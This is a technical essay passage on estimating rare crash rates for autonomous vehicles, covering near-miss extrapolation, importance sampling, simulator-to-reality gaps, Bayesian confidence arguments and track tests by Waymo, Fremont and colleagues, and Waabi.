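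### Extrapolating from near-misses to crashes

Civil engineers first used extreme value theory to estimate the greatest forces a structure would face over a long period. For driving, testers can apply it to near-misses, in a simulator or on the road, to estimate how often crashes happen. They need a score such as the brake threat number, which is the braking required to avoid a crash divided by the braking available. At a score of 1, braking can only just prevent the crash.

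One version of the method uses only the worst score in each block of time, such as a day, which wastes data when several near-misses happen in the same block. Another uses every peak above a threshold u and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them:

P(X > x) = ζ · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ζ is the probability of exceeding u, σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. Suppose that a car records 200 peaks above 0.5 in 100,000 km, and that σ is 0.05. The predicted frequency of reaching 1 depends heavily on ξ:

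| Shape ξ | Predicted frequency |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | Never |
| 0 | Once per 11 million km |
| 0.1 | Once per 510,000 km |

With 200 peaks, the 95% margin of error on ξ is roughly ±0.14, so the data could not rule out any of the three. A lower threshold would give more peaks, but the formula holds only far out in the tail, so including milder events can bias the fit.

Åsljung checked the method against crash statistics, using data from 250,000 km driven by people. A score based on the point where a crash becomes unavoidable gave credible estimates. However, the model could be fitted in two ways, and fitting it to only the most extreme events made the drivers look much safer than average. Åsljung attributed this to their being trained test drivers. This is plausible, but crash statistics for the general public cannot confirm it, and the conclusion depended on the choice of threshold.

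The method also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the recorded near-misses. But a car that cannot recognise an overturned lorry may drive smoothly for a million kilometres and then hit one at full speed, with no warning in its earlier braking record.

### Two landmark experiments

O'Kelly and colleagues tested two learned controllers on a simulated 2 km stretch of highway with five other cars. They counted a run as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds, so their estimates are not rates of injuries or deaths. They built the sampler by repeatedly simulating a batch of runs and shifting the sampling distribution towards the most dangerous ones. The final sampler tended to box in the tested car and made the vehicles behind it 20% faster.

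O'Kelly and colleagues reported that their sampler was 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling, but only for the rarer events. For the controller that relied on lidar, 100,000 runs with the sampler at the strictest threshold gave an estimate of 19.8 ± 8.9 per million, compared with 20 ± 14 for the same number of plain runs. At the mildest threshold, where about 1 plain run in 540 was dangerous, the two standard errors were almost the same. These comparisons leave out the 500,000 runs needed to build the sampler for this controller. Those runs would matter less if a developer could reuse the sampler on later releases. O'Kelly and colleagues found that the settings they had tuned on this controller also worked for one that used camera images.

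In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues reported much larger gains, of between a thousand and a hundred thousand times. They trained a neural network to decide how often a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move. Most moments in traffic have no bearing on a crash, so they removed those moments from the training data, which in one experiment meant 99.3% of all time steps. The testing environment also changes only one vehicle's behaviour, and only at critical moments. Everywhere else the ratio in the weight stays at or close to 1, which keeps the product from becoming extremely large or small.

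For a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, plain sampling needed 190 million simulated tests to reach the chosen precision, and the new method needed about 91,000. Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain tests to check the new method's weighted results. The two sets of results agreed, within the precision of the estimates, on the overall crash rate and on the types and severity of crashes. This is strong evidence that the method recovers the simulator's own crash rate.

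When the network trained on data from its own current behaviour, it underestimated the crash rate because the data left out crashes that this behaviour did not produce. The researchers solved this by collecting training data with a fixed policy that made a dangerous move 1% of the time.

The figure of a hundred thousand comes from two test tracks, where a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove among virtual vehicles. The car received their positions by radio, so its cameras and lidar did not have to detect them. Feng and colleagues also used simpler models of human driving on the tracks than in their main simulations. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas plain sampling would have needed more than 20 million on each. They calculated the numbers for plain sampling because that many tests could not be run on a track.

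### Work since 2025

Liu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the *Nature* study, used a similar method in 2026 to test a newer version of Autoware in a simulated town. They ran about 3,500 laps and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate. They gave the software the true positions of other road users, so the estimate doesn't account for perception errors.

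A failure rate this high is an undemanding test of a rare-event method, because plain sampling would estimate it to within 10% in about 33,000 simulated miles, which a computer cluster can easily run. For a controller as safe as a human driver, plain sampling would need about 33 million miles. The laps still helped find defects. In one case, the software planned a new path around a car entering a roundabout and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

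Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, study randomness in an AI agent's own actions instead of in its surroundings. They alter a generative model's weights so that it produces a rare event more often, then correct the probability estimate for the change. They tested this method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, and had independent estimates of every probability for comparison. Driving studies rarely have such a benchmark, though the 234 million plain tests in the *Nature* study provided one.

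*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives bounds on the estimated failure probability that hold for a finite number of runs. The usual standard error is an approximation, and it can be badly wrong when the runs so far have missed a few samples with large weights.

| Experiment | Physical parts | Simulated parts |
|---|---|---|
| O'Kelly and colleagues, highway | None | Car, sensor signals, road and traffic |
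| Feng and colleagues, main experiments | None | Car, road and traffic |
| Feng and colleagues, test tracks | Car, its computer and the road | All other vehicles |
| Warner and colleagues, truck | None; the planning software was the commercial product | Truck, position errors and traffic |
| Liu and colleagues, crash rate | None; the driving software was the real code | Car, road and traffic |

All these methods reduce only the sampling error. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the crash rate in their simulated traffic. They also say that this traffic can represent real-world safety because it comes from recorded driving, but their comparison with plain sampling does not test that claim. Li and colleagues criticise studies that report failure rates without any evidence that the results reflect real-world outcomes. In the wind example,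 if real gusts exceed 5 more often than the normal distribution predicts, 570 weighted runs and 350 million plain ones will give the same wrong answer.

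## Carrying a simulated failure rate over to the real world

In the wind example, simulated gusts follow a standard normal distribution and the controller fails whenever a gust exceeds 5, so the failure rate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If real gusts also follow a normal distribution but vary slightly more, with a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the real failure rate is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, almost ten times the simulated one. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the real rate is 54 times the simulated one.

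### Small errors grow in the tail

Someone who compared simulated and real gusts on ordinary days would find little wrong:

| Gusts above | Share in the simulator | Real share, standard deviation 1.1 | Real share, standard deviation 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 18.2% (1.1 times) | 20.2% (1.3 times) |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.5% (1.5 times) | 4.8% (2.1 times) |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.32% (2.4 times) | 0.62% (4.6 times) |
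| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ (9.6 times) | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (54 times) |

Running more simulations does not reveal the error. An error in the simulated physics has a similar effect. If the real controller fails at gusts above 4.5 instead of the simulated 5, the real failure rate is about twelve times the simulated rate.

Testers can measure real gusts, and a few hundred measurements would usually expose a 10% error in the standard deviation. To estimate the failure rate to within 10%, they would need to know the standard deviation to within about 0.4%, which takes about 34,000 measurements. That is far fewer than 350 million test runs, but only because the testers assume the normal curve still holds at 5, where they would almost certainly have no data.

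In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli saw little reason to believe that a model of software failure that is accurate at moderate failure rates stays accurate at extremely low ones. Experiments at moderate rates can disprove such a model but can't confirm that it holds at the low rates that matter.

### Situations that the simulator leaves out

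Suppose that one trip in 100,000 meets a condition the simulator does not model, such as a flooded underpass, and that the controller fails in 1% of those trips. The real failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁷ per trip, even if the simulator reports no failures in a trillion runs. In general,

p = P(M) × P(failure | M) + P(not M) × P(failure | not M)

where M means that the trip stays within what the simulator models. Simulation can estimate only P(failure | M), and the last product is a floor under the real rate.

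Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, suggested handling this conservatively, by treating the system as failing whenever an assumption does not hold in reality. In the example, that gives a rate of 10⁻⁵ from unmodelled conditions, a hundred times the floor. Testers then need to know only how often such conditions occur, which a fleet can measure without crashing. By the rule of three, 300,000 trips without an unmodelled condition would put the frequency of such conditions below 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per trip, the fleet would need 3 billion such trips. It would also have to recognise the conditions, because a car that mistakes a flooded road for a wet one would log the trip as ordinary.

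### Errors that every run shares

If a simulation produces k failures, the relative standard error from sampling is about 1/√k. Suppose simulators of a certain kind also tend to get the real rate wrong by 50% in either direction. The two errors combine to √(1/k + 0.5²), which is 51% after 100 simulated failures and 50% after a million. A direct count of four real failures also has a relative standard error of 50%, so no number of runs in such a simulator can estimate the real rate more precisely than that count does.

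Averaging over several simulators helps only if their errors differ. Butler and Finelli analysed a similar problem in aircraft computers, where separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer uses the majority result. If each version fails once per 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two should fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. If a shared misunderstanding instead made them fail together once per 10 million hours, over 300 times as often, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of finding no joint failure, and the engineers might take that as proof of independence. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Simulators that share a physics engine or a source of traffic data could easily have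 the same problem.

### Correcting simulated averages with paired tests

Paired tests can remove part of the simulator's error. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, adapted a statistical technique called control variates for this purpose. They run n scenarios both on the road and in simulation, and k more in simulation only. The estimate of the real average is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

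where F is the real result, G the simulated result for the same scenario, G′ a result from the simulation-only runs, and β a weight. If the simulator always makes distances a metre too long, that metre enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, and disappears. The simulator does not have to be right on average. Its results only have to rise and fall with the real ones, and the correlation ρ measures how closely they do. With the best choice of β, the variance is

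Var(μ̂) = (1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

In a test on intersections, Luo and colleagues had 138 pairs of real and simulated samples, plus 781 more simulated samples, from a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. They measured the closest distance to another vehicle, and the correlation (ρ) between real and simulated results was 0.995. The simulated data cut the variance by 83%, so the 138 pairs gave as narrow a confidence interval as 807 real samples alone. The gain depends on the correlation. When they measured how well a four-legged robot kept to its commanded velocity, ρ was only 0.07 and the simulator barely helped. A learned correction raised ρ to 0.62, after which 145 pairs were as informative as 200 real tests.

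A high correlation on ordinary distances is weak evidence about crashes. The correlation of 0.995 mostly reflects the simulator's ability to tell a gap of 5 metres from one of 25. The reported variances imply that the closest distances at intersections had a standard deviation of about 12, presumably in metres, so even with that correlation, a prediction from the simulator would typically miss the real distance by more than a metre. An error that size matters little when the average distance is about 10 metres, but it is often the difference between a near miss and a collision.

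Another of their experiments gives some reason for concern. It used simulations that need little computation, in which other vehicles followed fixed paths, to predict the results of closed-loop ones. The correlation was only about 0.43 for how often the time to collision fell below one second at intersections, compared with 0.79 for an average position error in scenes near long vehicles. The scenes differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they fit the suspicion that simulators' results agree less about dangerous moments than about routine ones.

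To apply the method to crashes, testers would set F and G to 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If none of the real trips ends in a crash, every F is 0 and the data contain no information about the correlation. Suppose testers knew anyway that the simulator misses 10% of real crashes and predicts an equal number of false ones. Then ρ would be about 0.9, and with unlimited simulation they would need about a fifth as many real trips. To estimate a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per trip with a 10% standard error, they would need 190 million real trips instead of a billion. Luo and colleagues say that measuring the tail is critical but outside the scope of their method. They also assume that all scenarios are drawn at random from real service conditions, whereas test teams tend to collect interesting ones.

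*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) estimates how large the gap between simulated and real results is in the worst few percent of scenarios, rather than on average. This is more useful for supporting a claim about tail risk. Without further assumptions, though, testing n random scenarios shows only, with 95% confidence, that the gap exceeds the largest one observed in at most about 3/n of all scenarios. Bounding the gap in all but one in 10 million scenarios would therefore require running about 30 million scenarios in the real world.

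### Putting a bound on the gap

Other researchers try to bound a model's error at every point and then design a controller that tolerates it. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, start with simple equations for a small wheeled robot and a detailed simulator that includes random noise. Their procedure has four steps:

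1. Choose a fine grid of positions and headings, and a finite set of commands.
2. At each combination, run the simulator 1,000 times for a hundredth of a second and compare the average result with the equations.
3. Fit a function that is at least as large as every difference, and add margins for the noise in the averages and for the points between the grid points.
4. Design a controller that reaches its target despite any disturbance up to that bound.

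A controller from an earlier version of the method, which ignored the noise, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller hit none in 1,000 runs, with a theoretical guarantee of about 96%.

The bound covers the gap between the equations and the simulator, not the gap between the simulator and reality that the title suggests. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the simulator is close to reality and leave measurements on a real robot to future work. The guarantee also concerns the average path, which can clear an obstacle that some individual paths hit. It also requires that a small change in the robot's state never cause a sudden jump in the result, a condition that collisions and slipping wheels may violate.

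Even with real measurements, the method would not suit very low failure rates. The chance that the bound is wrong falls only in inverse proportion to the number of repetitions, so reducing it from 4% to 10⁻⁷ with the same margins would take about 400 million repetitions at every grid point.

### Starting from prior confidence

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the observation that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim. When the claimed failure rate is tiny, even a small doubt can greatly raise the expected rate. An engineer who is 99% sure that a system's failure rate is 10⁻⁹, but allows a 1% chance that it is 10⁻⁶, should expect a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, roughly eleven times the claimed rate.

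Bayesian statistics can take such doubts into account, but it needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the failure rate before testing. When the tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on this prior, and developers can seldom justify its whole shape. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use three numbers:

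- the engineering goal ε, a failure rate that the developer tried to achieve
- the prior confidence θ that the vehicle meets this goal
- a lower limit on the failure rate, because even a perfect controller can suffer a burst tyre

Many priors fit these numbers. Zhao and colleagues prove which one gives the least confidence in the claim after testing, and use that one. For a record without failures, their result implies that claiming a rate below p with confidence c takes about

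n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

miles. Suppose that the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and that the developer wants 95% confidence in merely matching them. With θ at 90%, the fleet needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. With θ at 10%, it needs 476 million.

As p approaches ε, the required distance grows without limit, so no amount of driving can support a claim better than the original goal. A developer who begins with θ at 95% needs no miles. The method is therefore only as sound as the argument for θ, which Zhao and colleagues suggest basing on such things as simulation and the verification of simple safety subsystems. The conservative mathematics does not correct a θ that comes from a flawed simulator.

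They also consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A and now moves to city B. If the developer is certain that B is no more dangerous for the car than A, the car needs no more miles. At 99% certainty, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death, and at 80%, about 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a change of season on the same roads.

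The same formula can also apply with a simulator in place of city A and the road in place of city B. In the worst case, the controller almost never fails in simulation but fails at the rate p on the road, so the simulation gives false confidence. With θ at 90%, simulated miles alone can raise the confidence to 95% only if the developer is already about 96% sure that the real failure rate is no worse than the simulated one. At 80%, the developer would still have to drive about 160 million real miles, even with the most favourable number of simulated ones.

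Beyond a certain point, more success in simulation lowers confidence in the claim. If the developer is 96% sure of the simulator, 10 billion simulated miles without a death reduce that confidence from 95% to about 88%. A controller that only just met its goal would probably have caused a death by then, so the lack of deaths begins to suggest that the simulator cannot produce them. The exact figures depend on the worst-case prior, but it is reasonable to suspect the simulator.

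A log may record that a safety monitor failed four times without recording whether it braked for no reason or missed a danger each time. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively.

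### Comparing the two failure rates directly

A more direct check is to estimate the failure rate in both settings and see whether the results agree. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, call this risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if, with a confidence of at least 1 − α, its estimate lies within a tolerance ε of the real one (this ε is not the engineering goal above). They split the difference between the estimates into three parts:

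θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ = (θ̂ₛ − θₛ) + (θₛ − θᵣ) + (θᵣ − θ̂ᵣ)

The hats mark estimates, and the subscripts stand for simulation and reality. More data shrink the first and last parts, but only a better simulator can shrink the middle one.

In one invented example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator passes if there is at least 95% confidence that the true road and simulated rates are within 2 percentage points of each other. It fails, because the calculated confidence is 83%, and doubling the simulated runs raises this to only 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 runs and passes. A final batch of 50,000 runs gives a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a confidence interval of about 0.15 points either way. That interval covers only the uncertainty in the simulated rate. The check still allows the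 road rate to differ from the simulated rate by up to 2 points, more than ten times as much.

For rare failures, the check can be meaningless. If the real rate is 10⁻⁷, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no failures, and a simulator that cannot produce a failure will match them perfectly. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and treats a failed check as more informative than a passed one. It also notes that the normal approximation in the example breaks down for rare events. It proposes adding evidence about the quality of the simulator's physics and development through a Bayesian argument, which nobody had yet worked out in full.

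For a common scale, take a real failure rate of around 10⁻⁷ per trip:

| Method | Main assumptions | Real data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | Constant rate, independent trips | 30 million trips without failure for a 95% bound |
| Sim2Val | Random scenarios from real service, known correlation | 190 million trips for a 10% standard error, if ρ is 0.9 |
| Simulation-gap bounds | Smooth behaviour, limited noise, simulator close to reality | None in the published version, which gives no bound on the real rate |
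| Conservative Bayesian inference | Constant rate, independent trips, justified θ and a goal of 10⁻⁹ | 7.5 million trips without failure for 95% confidence if θ is 90%; 52 million if it is 10% |
| Risk estimation fidelity | Random scenarios, enough failures for a normal approximation | About a billion trips to estimate the real rate with a 10% standard error |

### Can testing ever establish very low rates?

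Software engineers had this argument long before driverless taxis existed. Civil aviation required some systems to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Two 1993 papers, one by Butler and Finelli and the other by Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing could not show that complex software met this requirement.

Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. On average, it fails once in 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement do not help much. For one experimental program, the trend implied that finding the last bug that needed fixing would take 340,000 years.

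Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of operation without failure. A good development process adds only modest support. If all eight earlier products met their targets, the ninth has a 90% chance of meeting its target, by similar reasoning.

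Fast simulation partly overcomes the limit on test length. Ten thousand computers, each running at 100 times real speed, would get through 10 billion hours in a little over a year. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that engineers could test much faster than real time, but they thought it useless for flight controls, which process ten or more inputs per second. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that cheap computing had eased the limit. They argued that confidence then depends on whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the program that checks each result. For an AI controller, the test equipment includes the simulator.

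Large fleets weaken the argument in a different way. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford to run more than ten copies at once, whereas a taxi company can run thousands of cars. Matching human drivers is also a less extreme target. At 25 mph, the death rate for human driving of 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, just within their "moderate" range. Their argument does not rule out showing that a fleet matches human drivers, but it fully applies to a claim that the fleet is 100 times safer.

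Another reply is to design the system so that no single part needs such strong evidence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design with a complex main channel and a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. The chance that both fail is at most the main channel's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the backup is imperfect. If these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, the product is 10⁻⁷, and testers need only about 30,000 trials without failure to support the first number at 95% confidence. The second number has to come from proof and analysis. This design suits a reactor's shutdown system better than a car, because a car's emergency brake still has to recognise pedestrians, which makes it hard to keep simple.

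Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is consistent with the view of Littlewood and Strigini. In 2011 they complained that people attributed to them a fixed limit on the reliability that evidence can support, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They had said only that each kind of evidence has some limit, which varies from system to system.

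A developer that cannot establish a very low failure rate before release can still limit how much harm a mistake would do. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which a fleet expands in stages and each stage relies on the safe operation before it. Littlewood and Strigini's formula illustrates why the stages should be small. Under the formula, if nothing is known about the failure rate beforehand, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a serious failure has a 91% chance of driving the next million without one, but only a 50% chance of driving another 10 million without one.

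## Driving tests run both in simulation and on the track or road

Paired tests supply the data for corrections such as Sim2Val, and regulators ask developers for similar comparisons. But researchers seldom compare whether the controller passed or failed. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed in 2026, 179 tried to reduce the reality gap, mostly by making the scene, the other road users or the sensor signals more realistic. While 107 compared sensor signals or perception results, only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. Eight of those 34 gave pass/fail results or counted how often the system disengaged.

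A more realistic camera image improves a test only if it changes what the controller does and that change can alter the result of the test. A tiny timing error may matter more if the car is near its braking limit. To trace an error from the sensor to the test result, researchers have to measure more than one thing along the way. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the measurements in their survey into four families: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Sixty-one studies used at least two families, nine used at least three, and three used all four. They could not tell how many of the 61 had connected an error in one family to a result in another. Their survey covered only peer-reviewed work, so companies may have done better comparisons in private.

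They call for benchmarks of paired tests that report four counts: scenarios that pass in both settings, fail in both, pass only in simulation (false confidence) and pass only in reality (false alarms). They also want routine scenarios kept separate from those near the pass mark. A single agreement figure is not enough, because a simulator that missed all 10 real failures in 1,000 scenarios could still agree with reality 99% of the time.

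### One pedestrian on a test track

Fremont and colleagues published enough detail in 2020 to fill in such a table. After simulating 1,294 encounters between Apollo and a hesitant pedestrian, they ran seven of the test cases at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The simulated intersection was a digital twin (a detailed virtual copy) of a real one there, built from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. On the track, Apollo drove a Lincoln saloon while a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

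Two of the cases had broken the 2.5-metre safety rule in simulation. Three had passed, but their parameter values were close to those of failures. The other two had passed, and all the cases with similar parameter values were also safe.

| Result in simulation | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.23 | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
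| Unsafe | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 |
| Safe, near failures | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| Safe, near failures | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| Safe, near failures | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 |
| Safe | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
| Safe | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

On the track, five of the eight runs that repeated simulated failures were unsafe, and 14 of the 15 that repeated simulated passes were safe. Only 2% of the random simulated cases had failed, so these results are good evidence that a simulator can help testers find real defects. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the six unsafe runs, the problem seemed to be planning, and Apollo typically switched back and forth between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking.

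The counts are much weaker evidence about false confidence. Of the 15 track runs of cases that passed in simulation, one was unsafe, a rate of 6.7% with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 32%. For the share of simulated failures that were unsafe on the track, the interval is 24% to 91%. Both intervals treat the runs as independent, although several were repeats of the same case. If cases are counted instead of runs, one of the five that passed in simulation had an unsafe run, and the interval widens to 0.5% to 72%.

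For a claim about rare failures, the rate of false confidence matters most, because almost all simulated runs of a good controller pass:

P(real failure) = P(sim failure) × P(real failure | sim failure) + P(sim pass) × P(real failure | sim pass)

With the 2% failure share and the rates from the track, the first product is 1.3% and the second is 6.5%, so more than four-fifths of the real violations would come from cases that the simulator passed. That figure is probably too high, because Fremont and colleagues chose three of their five passing cases for being close to failures. But the formula holds for any controller. To support a claim of 10⁻⁷ failures per scenario, the share of simulated passes that fail in reality must be no more than about 10⁻⁷. By the rule of three, showing this with random paired tests alone would take as many failure-free real runs as testing without a simulator.

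Testers could run fewer track tests if false confidence occurred only in cases that the car had narrowly passed in simulation, because they could concentrate on those cases. But in the one example at GoMentum, the car had passed by a wide margin in simulation. It stayed 5.85 metres from the dummy there, the second-largest distance of the seven cases, but came within 1.94 metres on the track.

In 17 of the 23 track runs, the car stayed further from the pedestrian than it had in simulation, and across all 23 it stayed about 1.5 metres further away on average. A car can therefore pass a test in simulation that would be dangerous on the road, even when the simulator is pessimistic on average.

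Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment. A person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, and GPS errors shifted the car's starting position. To separate these effects from the simulator's own errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the timings recorded on the track. The largest gap between the real and simulated paths was still 5 to 11, on a scale that combines metres and seconds. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed, by 1 to 4 on the same scale. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation came from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator.

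More runs would narrow the intervals, but slowly. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half a day to do about 25 runs. It would take 3,000 runs without a failure to put the rate of false confidence below 1 in 1,000. At 25 runs a day, that is 120 days of testing for one pedestrian at one intersection.

Some of the same researchers later looked for real data in existing recordings instead of running new track tests. In the method from *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021), a tester writes a program in the Scenic language that describes the simulated scene in which the perception software failed. An algorithm then finds every labelled recording that the program could have generated, and the tester runs the perception software on those. This can show that a perception failure found in simulation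 was a false alarm. However, each match is a single moment, so it can't show whether the car would have recovered a second later, and a sufficiently rare scene will have no match.

### Waymo's 70 track scenarios

Waymo repeats some of its simulated tests on a track to check the simulator behind one of its release decisions. Before it starts driverless service in a new area, it simulates scenarios in which another road user does something surprising, and compares its software with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. It used more than 13,000 of these scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) reports that Waymo also reproduces about 70 scenarios on a track before each launch, using the same software and soft mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists. A specialist sits behind the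 wheel but leaves the software in control even if the car is about to hit a mannequin.

The simulator has to meet two criteria:

- There are at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track.
- In most of the simulations, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, which usually means that it has braked later or less.

Both criteria guard against false confidence, but the collision criterion compares totals, so false alarms can offset missed collisions. The position criterion allows the simulated car to lag behind the real one in almost half the scenarios. Being ahead also isn't always more dangerous, since a car that arrives earlier may clear the crossing before the pedestrian steps out.

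Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator gives a conservative estimate of collisions, but they don't report how many collisions happened in either setting. Even if Waymo had drawn the 70 scenarios at random and the car had passed all of them both times, the upper bound on the rate of false confidence would be about 4%.

The track tests also leave out many of the crashes most likely to kill. Waymo could not let the car run into an ordinary car or lorry, because it can safely strike only a soft target. Conflicts with other vehicles made up 52% of the simulated scenarios. Soft dummy vehicles exist, but they have limited top speeds and can't move sideways quickly. High-speed conflicts and those involving trams are too dangerous or impractical to stage, so Waymo generates them entirely in simulation, including the sensor signals. An independent check would be most valuable for these scenarios.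 This set of tests does not cover sensor failures, which Waymo assesses by other methods.

Waymo's collection of scenarios also had gaps. Waymo reviewed 419 simulated conflicts based on its road testing and found that 106 had no counterpart among its existing scenarios. Many of these involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios to cover them.

Waymo does not use these tests to estimate a crash rate or weight the scenarios by how often they occur. A simulator that tends to be pessimistic may be adequate for deciding whether a release handles a fixed set of conflicts well enough.

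### What Waabi's 99.7% could mean in metres

Waabi makes a much stronger claim for the simulator in which it tests its driverless trucks. In a post announcing the 99.7% score, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, called it "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully reproduces real driving. Urtasun, the company's founder, defines the score as

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

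To calculate it, Waabi copies a moment from a real drive into the simulator, lets the same software drive on from there, and measures how far the simulated truck's path departs from the real truck's.

Urtasun rightly argues that comparing such pairs is better than comparing overall statistics, because a simulated truck and a real one could brake hard equally often for different reasons. One might falsely detect pedestrians in crowds, while the other misinterprets shreds of tyre on a motorway.

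The post does not state what the distance is relative to. TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* quotes an explanation from Urtasun: when a truck moving at 30 metres per second has advanced 30 metres, the simulator predicts positions to within 10 centimetres. Ten centimetres is 0.33% of 30 metres, so the score seems to divide the error by the distance travelled. Each comparison lasts about 20 seconds, in which a truck at that speed covers 600 metres. If the error keeps growing in proportion to distance, the scores translate as follows:

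| Score | Error after 30 m | Error after 600 m |
|---|---|---|
| 99.8% (highest of Waabi's five published examples) | 6 cm | 1.2 m |
| 99.7% (overall) | 9 cm | 1.8 m |
| 99.0% (lowest of the five) | 30 cm | 6 m |

Whether 1.8 metres matters depends on its direction. It makes little difference along the road if the next vehicle is 60 metres ahead. But a truck 2.6 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 55 centimetres to spare on each side, so moving 1.8 metres sideways would put it well into the next lane. The published formula does not separate the two directions.

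Averaging is a bigger problem for claims about tail risk. Suppose Waabi compares 1,000 snippets and the error is 0.25% in 999 of them. In the other, the simulated truck stops for debris while the real truck drives on, and they end up 300 metres apart, an error of 50%. The average error is still 0.3% and the score 99.7%, although the simulator got the only emergency wrong. Averages also hide differences within a single run. In the four GoMentum runs that Fremont and colleagues simulated again, the difference at the worst point was roughly five to eight times the average along the path.

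The choice of snippets also matters. Waabi says it has run many thousands, including some with hard braking, but the five examples it published are lane changes, merges and an exit ramp. Urtasun's main argument for simulation is that trucks on long, straight motorways rarely meet dangerous situations by chance. Such situations are likewise rare in the recordings that Waabi uses to validate the simulator.

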